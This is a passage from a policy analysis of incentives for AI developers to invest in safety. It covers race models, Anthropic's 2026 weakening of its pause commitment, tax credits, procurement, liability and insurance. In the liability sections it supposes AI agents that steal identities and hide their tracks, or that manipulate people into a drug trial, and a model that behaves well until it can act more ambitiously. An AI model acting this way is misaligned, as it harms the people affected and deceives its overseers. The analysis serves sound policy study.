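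Voluntary safety commitments could remove the need to know the risk in advance. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two developers can each offer, before it begins, to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both sign, and a developer that signs and then breaks it faces a sanction from its rival or an outside institution. A developer that refuses to sign can take risks without penalty.

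When the risk is low, developers mostly refuse to sign the agreement, and they innovate freely. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the most successful strategy is to work safely with a rival that signs, punish it if it cheats, and take risks against one that refuses. If sanctions are weak, some developers sign and then cheat, which undermines the agreement. Copying a rival's last move does not help either, according to the 2020 paper.

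The structure of the industry may also matter. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that the dilemma shrinks and regulation is less necessary when a few developers have far more connections and influence than the rest.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its safety policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the development and deployment of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped this promise on 24 February 2026.

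Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This reasoning is very close to that of the race model.

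Anthropic (2026) gave reasons other than competition when it announced the change. It wrote that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help someone build a weapon. It added that governments had turned towards competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards. It cited RAND, an American research organisation, which judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

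The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will match their precautions or wait until it can. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, where the race model predicts that developers will take the fewest precautions.

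The commitment to match careful competitors resembles the successful strategy in the 2021 model. But Anthropic's rivals have signed nothing, and the policy sets no penalty for breaking the commitment. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and expects to often lack the information to be sure. More information about rivals would help, particularly about how careful they are, since the commitment largely depends on that. The warning from Armstrong and colleagues is about information on rivals' capabilities.

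The decision is decent evidence for the race model, although a company has an interest in blaming its competitors. Anthropic weakened its promise because it expected safety and competition to conflict, but it admitted that this conflict had not yet forced it to pause. It had introduced safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 at what it called a reasonable cost.

Critics think the damage goes beyond one company. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, and faster development encourages developers to weaken their commitments further.

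The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, later led a public campaign against Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before the company first sold shares to the public. It objects that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses safety as a brand, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Anthropic announced its February decision with a long explanation, so "quietly" is unfair, but the rest of the complaint about weaker pledges is accurate.

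The share sale raised a record of more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86*, the Center's own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The criticism did not deter investors, though nobody knows what the sale would have raised without it. Anthropic may suffer in other ways. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it is losing allies who helped make the company what it is.

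### Have customers or reputation made developers safer?

The best example of reputation influencing developers also involves Anthropic. Within months of its 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later added filters to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic had hoped for this kind of "race to the top" and presents it as a success of its policy. The timing is consistent with that account, but the other companies may have had their own reasons. Anthropic also writes that the policy pushed its staff to build better filters, because they had to meet the policy's standard before releasing a model.

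Being publicly ranked on safety has evidently not led every developer to improve. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked more with outside testers. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, but this is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, since xAI's fall alone would have lifted Meta by one place. Mistral disputes the method, arguing in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the ranking penalises open models, whose users can add the safeguards they need.

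A valuable customer can also change what developers are willing to sell. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Military work is not necessarily unsafe, though, and a military customer may demand very reliable systems.

Jacob Coxon, who spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). This is the judgement of one former insider.

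None of these cases isolates the effect of customers on safety spending. That would require data on how much developers spent on particular safety measures and whether buyers paid more as a result.

### Which assumptions decide between the two pictures?

The size of the winner's share matters more than how much safety slows developers down. In the model by Han and co-authors, developers choose safety by themselves when the risk is above a certain level. If better tools cut the speed advantage of unsafe work from 50 percent to 10 percent, that level falls only from 78 to 70 percent, because even a slightly faster developer takes the whole prize.

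Suppose instead that the two developers split the prize in proportion to their speed. In the earlier example, with a 50 percent chance of disaster, a safe developer would earn 1 against a safe rival and 1.2 against an unsafe one, because an unsafe rival brings the prize forward. An unsafe developer would earn 0.9 against a safe rival and 0.75 against an unsafe one. Each developer would therefore earn more by being safe, whatever the rival did, and the dilemma would disappear. Both thresholds become 1 − 1/*v*, so developers choose safety exactly when it is better for the pair.

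The AI industry has so far looked more like a shared market than a race with one prize. Several developers sell competing models, and Abiri describes a narrowing gap between American and Chinese models, which suggests that leads do not last. But if developers believe that the first company to build self-improving AI will leave the others far behind, they have reason to act as though the winner takes everything, even if that belief is wrong.

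Market pressure for safety also depends on customers noticing the harm and bearing some of it themselves. A travel agency soon discovers that its chatbot misleads travellers, but it has no way to judge whether the same model slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe. A developer can therefore spend a lot on preventing everyday mistakes and far too little on preventing a disaster.

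## Can governments pay developers to work on safety?

Governments could pay for the work on rare disasters that customers have little reason to fund. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposed a plan for this in April 2026 called "catalytic regulation". Arbel wants the US government to reward safety in five ways: a tax credit for developers' safety research, a tax credit for customers who buy certified systems, preference in public contracts, a licensing scheme for safety patents, and public awards.

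Arbel argues for rewards partly because they are politically appealing and partly because nobody yet knows enough about AI safety to write good mandates. Research the government funds now could produce the standards that a later law enforces, or that courts use to decide what counts as reasonable care.

Arbel's favourite example is Volvo. In 1959 the Swedish carmaker introduced the three-point seat belt and let its competitors copy it. Ford had sold seat belts as a $9 extra in 1956 and gained no advantage over Chevrolet. Volvo built a lasting reputation for safety, and says that seat belts have since saved over a million lives.

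The story supports subsidies less than it seems to. Volvo acted without a subsidy, and Ford's failure suggests that safety does not always sell. Three-point belts took decades to become universal, and during that time a federal law began requiring seat belts in new cars. Car buyers can also see a seat belt, and engineers can crash-test it. Arbel concedes that AI has no equivalent yet.

### What would a research credit pay for?

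A tax credit lets a company subtract a share of certain spending from its tax bill. US law already offers one for research in general. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose another for AI safety alone, arguing that it can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

According to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft article, four kinds of spending would qualify under the draft: alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended; tests of how well a model withstands deliberate attacks; interpretability research, which studies how a model reaches its outputs; and staff training in secure design. According to the draft, nobody can measure safety investment precisely, but waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research. The draft therefore proposes starting with broad categories that officials can verify and refining them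 later.

The developer would document its own safety work, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, would check the claim. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Arbel (2025) suggests that the IRS could draw on its experience with ordinary research claims and on emerging industry benchmarks. An auditor can confirm that a company paid twelve researchers and rented chips for a project, but would find it much harder to confirm that the project made any model safer. The company would receive the credit either way. Narotzki warns that tax officials may need retraining or outside experts to judge such claims.

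According to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), the draft also included escalating tax penalties for developers that fail to meet safety standards, with the revenue going to public safety research. The published article describes taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers. This is a weak deterrent by itself, because a developer that has claimed $10 million in credits can lose only $10 million, however much damage its model does, and it has a reason to keep quiet about failures.

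Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has a more detailed rival proposal. It would give developers a 25 percent credit for research in eight areas, including security, alignment, data privacy and fairness. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings with sensitive details removed, and maintain a public safety policy. The Treasury and the IRS would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

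The publication rule helps by spreading discoveries to rivals and giving outsiders something to judge besides receipts. The policy rule is weaker because it specifies which subjects a policy must cover but lets the developer decide how strict to be. A developer could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and probably keep its credit.

### How would a credit change a developer's budget?

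Arbel compares the credit to a nudge when a research director decides where to send the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. Suppose a team can take on either of two projects, each costing $10 million. A capability project would bring in $13 million for the developer, and a safety project would bring in $11 million by making the product more reliable. The table shows the developer's profit from each.

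| Tax rules | Capability project | Safety project |
|---|---|---|
| No credits | $3 million | $1 million |
| 25 percent credit for safety | $3 million | $3.5 million |
| 10 percent for capability, 25 percent for safety | $4 million | $3.5 million |
| 10 percent for both, plus 25 percent for safety | $4 million | $4.5 million |

A 25 percent credit changes the decision in the second row but not in the third, because there capability research also earns a credit. Building a new AI model often qualifies for the existing US research credit, which rewards experiments that resolve technical uncertainty. A safety credit therefore has to come on top of the general research credit or be large enough to outweigh it. ARI says its credit would complement existing incentives.

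OpenAI has asked for the general credit to cover more of its computing costs. The law already allows a credit for renting computers for research, but Treasury rules may exclude capacity that a company reserves for itself in someone else's data centre. The Bloomberg Tax opinion article *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* supports the change. The change would make safety research cheaper, but most of the benefit would probably go to capability research, on which developers spend far more.

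A 25 percent credit also does little to encourage measures that mainly protect outsiders. The measure in the first section's example cost $10 million and saved the developer $4 million, so the developer would need a credit of just over 60 percent to come out ahead. With a 25 percent credit, it would still lose $3.5 million. The credit changes a decision only if the developer expects to recover at least three-quarters of the cost without it, which is more likely for measures that improve everyday reliability than for those that prevent a catastrophe.

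How a tax incentive is calculated can matter as much as its rate. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* illustrates ARI's proposal with an imaginary developer that has $1 billion of income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel treats 25 percent of that spending, or $10 million, as income exempt from tax. At the US corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the exemption would save the developer only $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of what it spent. A true 25 percent tax credit would save it the full $10 million.

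Haykel's example also applies the 25 percent to the whole $40 million, as long as spending has risen. With a true credit, a developer that spent $39.9 million last year could spend $100,000 more and collect $10 million. Congress could limit the credit to the increase, but then an extra dollar of research this year would earn 25 cents now and raise next year's baseline by a dollar. If spending kept growing, the developer would lose 25 cents of credit next year, leaving a net gain of about two cents at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. Crediting only spending above the level of a fixed past year would avoid both problems, although it would favour developers that neglected safety in that year.

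A credit is also worth little to a company that owes no tax, so a developer that makes a loss might ignore it. Haykel suggests letting such companies receive the credit as cash or transfer it to another company.

### Can officials tell safety research from capability research?

Arbel thinks the most serious objection is the overlap between safety and capability research that Gan describes. If the credit covers work that serves both, taxpayers may be paying for more powerful models.

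*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, examined this problem in safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Across dozens of models, it found that scores on many of these benchmarks rose with general capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety. The paper proposed defining safety research as work on goals that are measurably separate from general capability.

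That definition would make a credit harder to abuse, but it would exclude some valuable work. For example, training a model to understand what its user wants might improve both safety and capability, and society could still want more of it. Measurement is also still difficult. Anthropic expressed doubts about its own tests in February 2026, and Arbel still treated the benchmark problem as unsolved two months later.

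Arbel replies that developers already have all the incentive they need to work on capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially given the risk to their reputation. But this doesn't address developers that relabel existing research. With a 25 percent credit, a developer could leave its research unchanged, describe $40 million of it as safety work, and gain $10 million.

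Arbel and Eyal-Cohen's better answer is the audit, which would have to compare what researchers did with what the company claimed. The publication rule would also help, since outside experts could see whether a supposed safety project had produced anything useful for safety. Neither would settle cases where the same experiment serves both purposes. Congress could offer a lower rate for those, which would at least limit the cost of a mistake.

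### Would the credit pay for work that developers would do anyway?

A credit can waste public money even when companies claim it honestly. If companies would have done nine-tenths of the research anyway, a 25 percent credit costs taxpayers $2.50 for each dollar of new research. When less than a quarter of the research is new, the government would do better to hire researchers or give grants. A modest subsidy can also lead other companies to cut their own safety work, as in the supply-chain model.

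The credit also looks small next to developers' budgets. Anthropic's operating expenses exceeded $12 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). If 1 percent of that went to qualifying research, a 25 percent credit would be worth $30 million.

Arbel replies that developers have plenty of money and the credit only has to change where the next dollar goes. OpenAI broke its promise of computing power for its safety team, which suggests that how developers allocate resources is part of the problem. Arbel is right about projects that a developer nearly chose anyway, such as the one in the table. The argument is less convincing when computing power is scarce and another use of the chips earns far more.

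The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 is Arbel's main evidence that a credit can redirect a rich industry. The law encourages companies to develop drugs for rare diseases, mostly defined as those that affect fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. Arbel writes that hundreds of these drugs won approval in the decades after the law passed, in an area that companies had largely abandoned.

The tax credit is not solely responsible for this. The law also gives a successful drug seven years of exclusive sales for its approved use. That reward grows with the drug's price, and an AI research credit offers nothing similar. The drug credit originally covered half the cost of clinical trials, but Congress cut it to a quarter in 2017. Critics complain that companies define a narrow group of patients to qualify, then sell the same drug much more widely.

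A tax credit for AI safety research would be easier to game than one for drug development. Officials can estimate how many people have a disease, and regulators decide after clinical trials whether a drug is safe and effective. No agency makes a similar decision about interpretability methods. The drug precedent is good evidence that companies respond to a generous package of rewards, but it offers little guidance on whether a 25 percent credit would produce useful safety research.

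### Rewards for buyers, inventors and winners

Arbel's second credit would go to customers. A business that used a certified AI system might, for example, get a tax credit worth 10 percent of what it paid for each token, the fragment of text by which developers usually charge. Certification would cover how well the system resists attack and misuse, how far experts can interpret its reasoning, and whether it might behave well in training while pursuing other aims. Arbel bases the idea on tax breaks for energy-efficient appliances and expects it to influence foreign developers that sell in the United States.

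This credit would reward a finished product instead of a research budget, so it avoids the problem of relabelled research. But its cost depends on how much customers buy. Suppose developers can raise their prices enough to capture half of the credit. A developer would then need $120 million of eligible sales to gain the $6 million that changes its decision in the original example, and the credit would cost taxpayers $12 million. With $5 billion of eligible sales, taxpayers would pay $500 million to encourage the same $10 million measure. A simple pass mark also gives a certified developer no reason to improve further.

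The credit would also work only as well as the certificate. Inspectors can measure an appliance's electricity use, but they have no reliable test for hidden aims in an AI model. Arbel proposes starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year.

The patent proposal addresses a different problem, which is that rivals can copy a safety discovery for free. Inventors would have to license patented safety methods to everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, so they would earn a modest royalty but could not shut out rivals. The patents may be hard to enforce, because a developer can use a patented training method in its own data centre without outsiders noticing. The scheme also differs from the Volvo story, in which the inventor let others use the idea for free.

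Awards are the cheapest of the five rewards. Arbel suggests a presidential medal for about three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. Arbel also suggests a public ranking of who solves recognised safety problems first. The model is the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which the US government created in 1987 to encourage better goods and services. It carries no cash prize. Arbel cites an estimate that its benefits were about 820 times its costs, mostly because companies improved their processes to try to win it.

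That figure deserves some scepticism. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the award, commissioned the analysis. An award without a cash prize also costs so little that even modest benefits produce a very large ratio. Some of the companies might have improved without the award.

Arbel also cites the Voluntary Protection Programs, in which the US workplace safety agency recognises exemplary worksites with a flag and a listing on its website. Participants have injury rates about 50 percent below the average for their industries. But a worksite generally needs a below-average injury rate to enter the top tier, so much of the difference probably existed before it joined. A fair test would compare injury rates at participating worksites and at similar ones that did not apply, both before and after the participants joined.

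Arbel argues that developers can't fake prestige, since nobody can consistently top a public ranking without real technical achievement. *Safetywashing* gives a reason to doubt this, because if the ranking uses benchmarks that improve with general capability, the most powerful model may come first even if its developer has done no special safety work. An award chosen by experts could avoid this problem, but it would depend on their judgement.

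### What do governments fund now?

The US has not adopted a safety credit. ARI lobbied Republicans in March 2025 to include its version in that year's budget bill, according to Axios (2025), but Congress passed the bill without it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Before 1 January 2029, will either the U.S. or UK enact a* (2025), which remains open until 2029, asks forecasters about a related tax incentive for companies whose AI models pass an independent security audit.

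The United Kingdom gives grants through the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research run by its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, reported that the fund had just over £15 million in 2025, including up to $1 million from Canada's AI Safety Institute. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, with an average grant of about £450,000, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

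Some of the fund's money comes from AI developers, rather than going to them as in Arbel's plan. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and Anthropic and Microsoft also support the fund. A public body organises the research, which takes place outside the companies' own laboratories. Funding outside research avoids paying a developer for work it would have done anyway, and independent researchers can test ideas that would not suit a company's products. But they may lack access to the most capable models, and their discoveries still have to reach the developers before they can make those models safer.

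The government promised a second round of the fund for summer 2026, but the AI Security Institute later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. An earlier scheme gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, to protect services such as healthcare and finance from AI risks, according to the Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

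Much larger sums followed in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute to test models and develop technical standards. It also promised £165 million for defences against biological threats and £130 million for cybersecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million of credits for using their models in the biological work.

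Most of this money pays for public testing and defences against misuse. None of these items directly rewards a developer for making its next model safer. The package includes a £15 million prize, but it is for AI solutions to public policy problems, starting with healthcare. At the exchange rate Reuters gives, the institute's extra £120 million is worth about $160 million, or roughly 1.3 percent of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025. Such sums can matter a great deal to independent researchers but make little difference to a developer's budget.

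### Can public contracts reward safety?

A government can also reward safety with money it was going to spend anyway. Arbel's proposed AI Safety Charter would give developers that lead on safety priority in federal contracts, faster security clearances, simpler compliance procedures and access to government data for safety research. Arbel cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that paid for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, as a precedent. The government ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. For example, it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine.

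Advance purchase worked well there because the government could describe what it wanted and an independent regulator could judge whether a product met that description. For AI, a government might promise to buy a tool that detects hidden aims in a model if the tool passes a test set by outside experts. The Charter is vaguer because it rewards general leadership on safety, and someone has to decide which developers have shown it.

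It also assumes that the government wants its suppliers to be careful. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, shows that a public buyer can press a supplier to be less careful. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had relaxed its terms for national security work but still banned using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

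In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused two days later. In March the department declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk" and ordered its removal within 180 days. The order also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

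Courts have split over the department's two designations, which rested on separate legal powers. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that in August a judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one, finding that the department had ample support for its view of the risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

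The department has an argument, since a democratic government may not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations its software can support. The two bans also concern how a customer uses a model rather than whether the model is safe. But the developer had set them to prevent harm, and it lost a customer by keeping them.

Anthropic could afford to refuse. Even if all $200 million had come in one year, it would have equalled less than 2 percent of the company's operating expenses. A smaller developer, or one that depended on defence contractors, might have given in. Rivals that want military contracts have also seen what happened to Anthropic when it kept its limits. Arbel takes the dispute as proof that federal purchasing matters even to the leading developers. It does, but that makes the Charter depend heavily on who controls the purchasing. Congress could reduce that dependence by writing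 the safety preference into law and having an independent body decide who qualifies. But unless Congress also limited the department's power to exclude suppliers, a developer could earn the preference and still lose its military work over its safety limits.

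## Do liability and insurance reward safer developers?

Liability applies even to developers that turn down government contracts, because they can't opt out of being sued. It also lets developers choose how to prevent harm, so officials don't have to know in advance which precautions work.

The law professor Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that liability suits AI because people disagree so widely about how dangerous AI is. Lawmakers need some agreement about a risk before they can pass a strict rule. Liability can work without that agreement, because developers pay only if their models cause harm. It also gives a company a reason to keep looking for precautions, whereas a company that has complied with a rule has little reason to do more.

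### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence law, a developer pays damages only if it failed to take reasonable care. In principle, a court compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented, but according to Trout, courts mostly compare the defendant's behaviour with industry practice.

Courts consider only a narrow part of a defendant's behaviour. When the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. If a developer runs all the usual tests and someone then tricks its model into running a huge scam, the developer probably owes nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards might fail.

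Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil wants them to apply it to frontier AI too.

Strict liability makes developers take more care than negligence does, and it also reduces risky activity, on which negligence has little effect. Suppose a developer expects to earn $20 million from releasing a model that, even with every standard precaution, would cause an expected $30 million of harm to outsiders. An unusual extra precaution would cost $5 million and prevent $8 million of that harm. Under negligence, the developer expects to pay nothing because it has met the standard, so it skips the extra precaution and releases the model. Under strict liability, the extra precaution would save it a net $3 million, but it would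 still face $22 million of expected claims plus the $5 million cost. That is more than the $20 million it would earn, so it holds the model back until it can make the model safer.

Holding the model back is the right decision only if the $20 million covers everything that people gain from it. Weil argues that strict liability would not slow worthwhile AI much, because developers and their customers would still be willing to pay for it. This is convincing for benefits that customers pay for, but less so for a model that speeds up medical research, if most of the gain goes to future patients who pay the developer nothing.

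Weil also helped design a narrower rule, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. If a user told an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent stole people's identities and covered its tracks, current law would require the victims to prove that the developer had missed a specific precaution that would have protected them. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if the victims showed that a human who did the same thing would be liable, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen the agent's conduct.

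### Harm larger than the company

Liability works poorly when a company can't afford to pay for the damage it causes. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A firm worth $10 billion that has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm creates an expected harm of $1 billion, but its expected payment is only $100 million. Halving the chance of disaster would be worth $500 million to society but only $50 million to the firm. Halving the size of the disaster would be worth nothing to the firm, because $50 billion of damage would still bankrupt it.

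Trout concluded that developers' inability to pay for the harm they cause is not the main problem with frontier developers' incentives, despite expecting to find that it was. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2025 Trout thought that a $20 billion claim could bankrupt several start-ups, possibly including Anthropic, though Anthropic's later share sale made its bankruptcy much less likely. Trout also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because the race and their own optimism influence them more. This is a guess about two people, and a catastrophe could cost far more than $20 billion. But the guess fits the race model, in which developers cut precautions even though they would lose everything in a disaster.

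Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. Courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident shows that a developer was running an uninsurable risk. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. The victims can sue for their injuries, but the manipulation suggests that a similar system could do something much worse.

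In the example of the $10 billion firm, the damages would have to make up the missing $0.9 billion. Their required size depends on how many near misses happen for every catastrophe.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Punitive damages needed in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | $90 billion |
| 10 | $9 billion |
| 100 | $900 million |
| 1,000 | $90 million |

The firm could not pay the first sum. It could pay the last two, but the second would nearly destroy it. Weil accepts that the proposal fails if near misses are rare, and would then consider requiring government approval for models, as for drugs. Near misses could well be rare for the most worrying systems because, as Weil points out, a model that understood its situation might behave well until it had a chance to do something more ambitious.

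*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises other objections to using punitive damages this way. Doing so would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Courts would probably estimate the risk inconsistently, and a developer might decide that good lawyers were a better investment than safety research. Developers could also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil concedes this last point in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, but replies that damages should depend heavily on whether preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk.

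That reply would require a jury to make a difficult estimate of the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened. This weakens the appeal of liability, which was that nobody had to agree on the risk in advance.

Trout would rather have the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk, and cover catastrophic losses itself. The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Experts would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted, which in theory rewards honesty as long as they expect most others to be honest. The fees could help fund safety research. The scheme would be both insurance and a tax on risk, and it depends on a survey method that Trout says needs more testing. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can leave the public with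 the losses while companies keep the profits. The fees would reduce that problem if they were high enough to reflect the risk.

### The case against broad liability

Investors in AI start-ups have argued in detail against making developers liable for everything their models do. One example is *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in such companies and so has a financial interest in the outcome.

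In a16z's view, the law should punish people who use AI to do harm, because regulating development is only an indirect way to prevent that harm. Someone who commits fraud with a chatbot should be liable for it. If the developer had to pay instead, it would refuse whole categories of requests or give vaguer answers, and honest users would lose a valuable tool. Developers would also be less willing to release open models, since they can't control what people do with them. Start-ups would suffer most because they can't afford long lawsuits, and the market could become a "liability cartel" of large companies.

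The firm therefore wants courts to presume that users are liable for what they prompt a model to produce, unless the developer is clearly responsible, for example because it designed the product for wrongdoing. It also suggests that lawmakers consider capping damages and setting a deadline for claims after a product's release. Each defendant would pay only for its own share of the fault.

This is a reasonable approach to deliberate misuse if the victim can find the user and the user can pay. It offers less to the victims of the identity-stealing agent, whose user asked only for a profitable business. A cap on damages would also make the problem of large harms worse. If the law limited the $10 billion firm's liability to $1 billion, its expected payment would fall from $100 million to $10 million, while the expected harm would stay at $1 billion. Applying strict liability only to frontier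 models would directly spare most start-ups, which are a fair concern.

Other critics think liability does too little. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, but accepts that liability can't pay for research that benefits everyone, and that nobody could sue over misinformation in an election. A developer would also escape liability if publishing its methods led a rival to rush out a dangerous product.

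### When does insurance make developers safer?

Insurance can turn a remote chance of a lawsuit into a yearly bill. If insurers charge careful developers lower premiums, safety work saves them money immediately. Insurers can also inspect developers, make them pay part of any loss, or refuse to cover them unless they take certain precautions. Cyber insurers, for example, often require a second login step besides a password. American car insurers went further by funding crash tests and lobbying for compulsory airbags.

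Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance. If the $10 billion firm had to buy that much at a premium equal to the expected payout, it would pay $200 million, and its total expected cost would rise from $100 million to $300 million. That is still far below the $1 billion of expected harm. The firm would not buy the insurance voluntarily, because bankruptcy already protects it from those losses.

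Insurance can also make people less careful, since someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh this effect. Insurers can contribute most when other pressures to take care are weak, as with rare disasters that harm people who are not customers. They also work harder to prevent harm when they hold a few very large policies rather than thousands of small ones, because they can't wait for claims and learn from them. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for catastrophic spills and leaks appears to reduce harm, while cover for routine pollution sometimes increases it.

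Trout also finds that insurance works better under strict liability than under negligence. An insurer can reduce claims by preventing accidents or by helping its customers avoid blame, and avoiding blame is easier under negligence. A company that insured the whole industry under negligence might even prefer low safety standards, because higher standards would make all its customers easier to sue.

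Based on these findings, Trout rejects a broad insurance requirement with limits of around $100 million, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would insure themselves through captives (insurance companies they own). Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, and would ban captives.

Ordinary insurers would probably not sell that much cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects premiums of 6 to 10 percent of the limit for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and expects cover much above $500 million to be scarce. Governments should therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry form a pool if developers do not.

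A mutual insurer returns its surplus to its members, so they all gain when accidents become rarer. Members have reason to watch each other, and they can lend the insurer engineers who understand the technology. The insurer could also pay for safety research that benefits them all.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), could gain from a legal requirement, though it did not fund the research. The plan's main weakness is pricing. Trout concedes that insurers may struggle to tell careful developers from careless ones, and may have to base premiums on the size of the business and the industries it serves. Such premiums discourage risky activity but don't reward care. A mutual run by a handful of rivals might also be too lenient with its members. To guard against this, Trout proposes requiring a high financial strength rating, which would make it harder for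 the mutual to charge too little.

### The records of nuclear and cyber insurance

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for a specialised insurer. In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build reactors because they could not get affordable insurance. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 required utilities to carry insurance, channelled liability to the plant operator, capped that liability, and provided government money for losses beyond the insured amount. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to provide this insurance.

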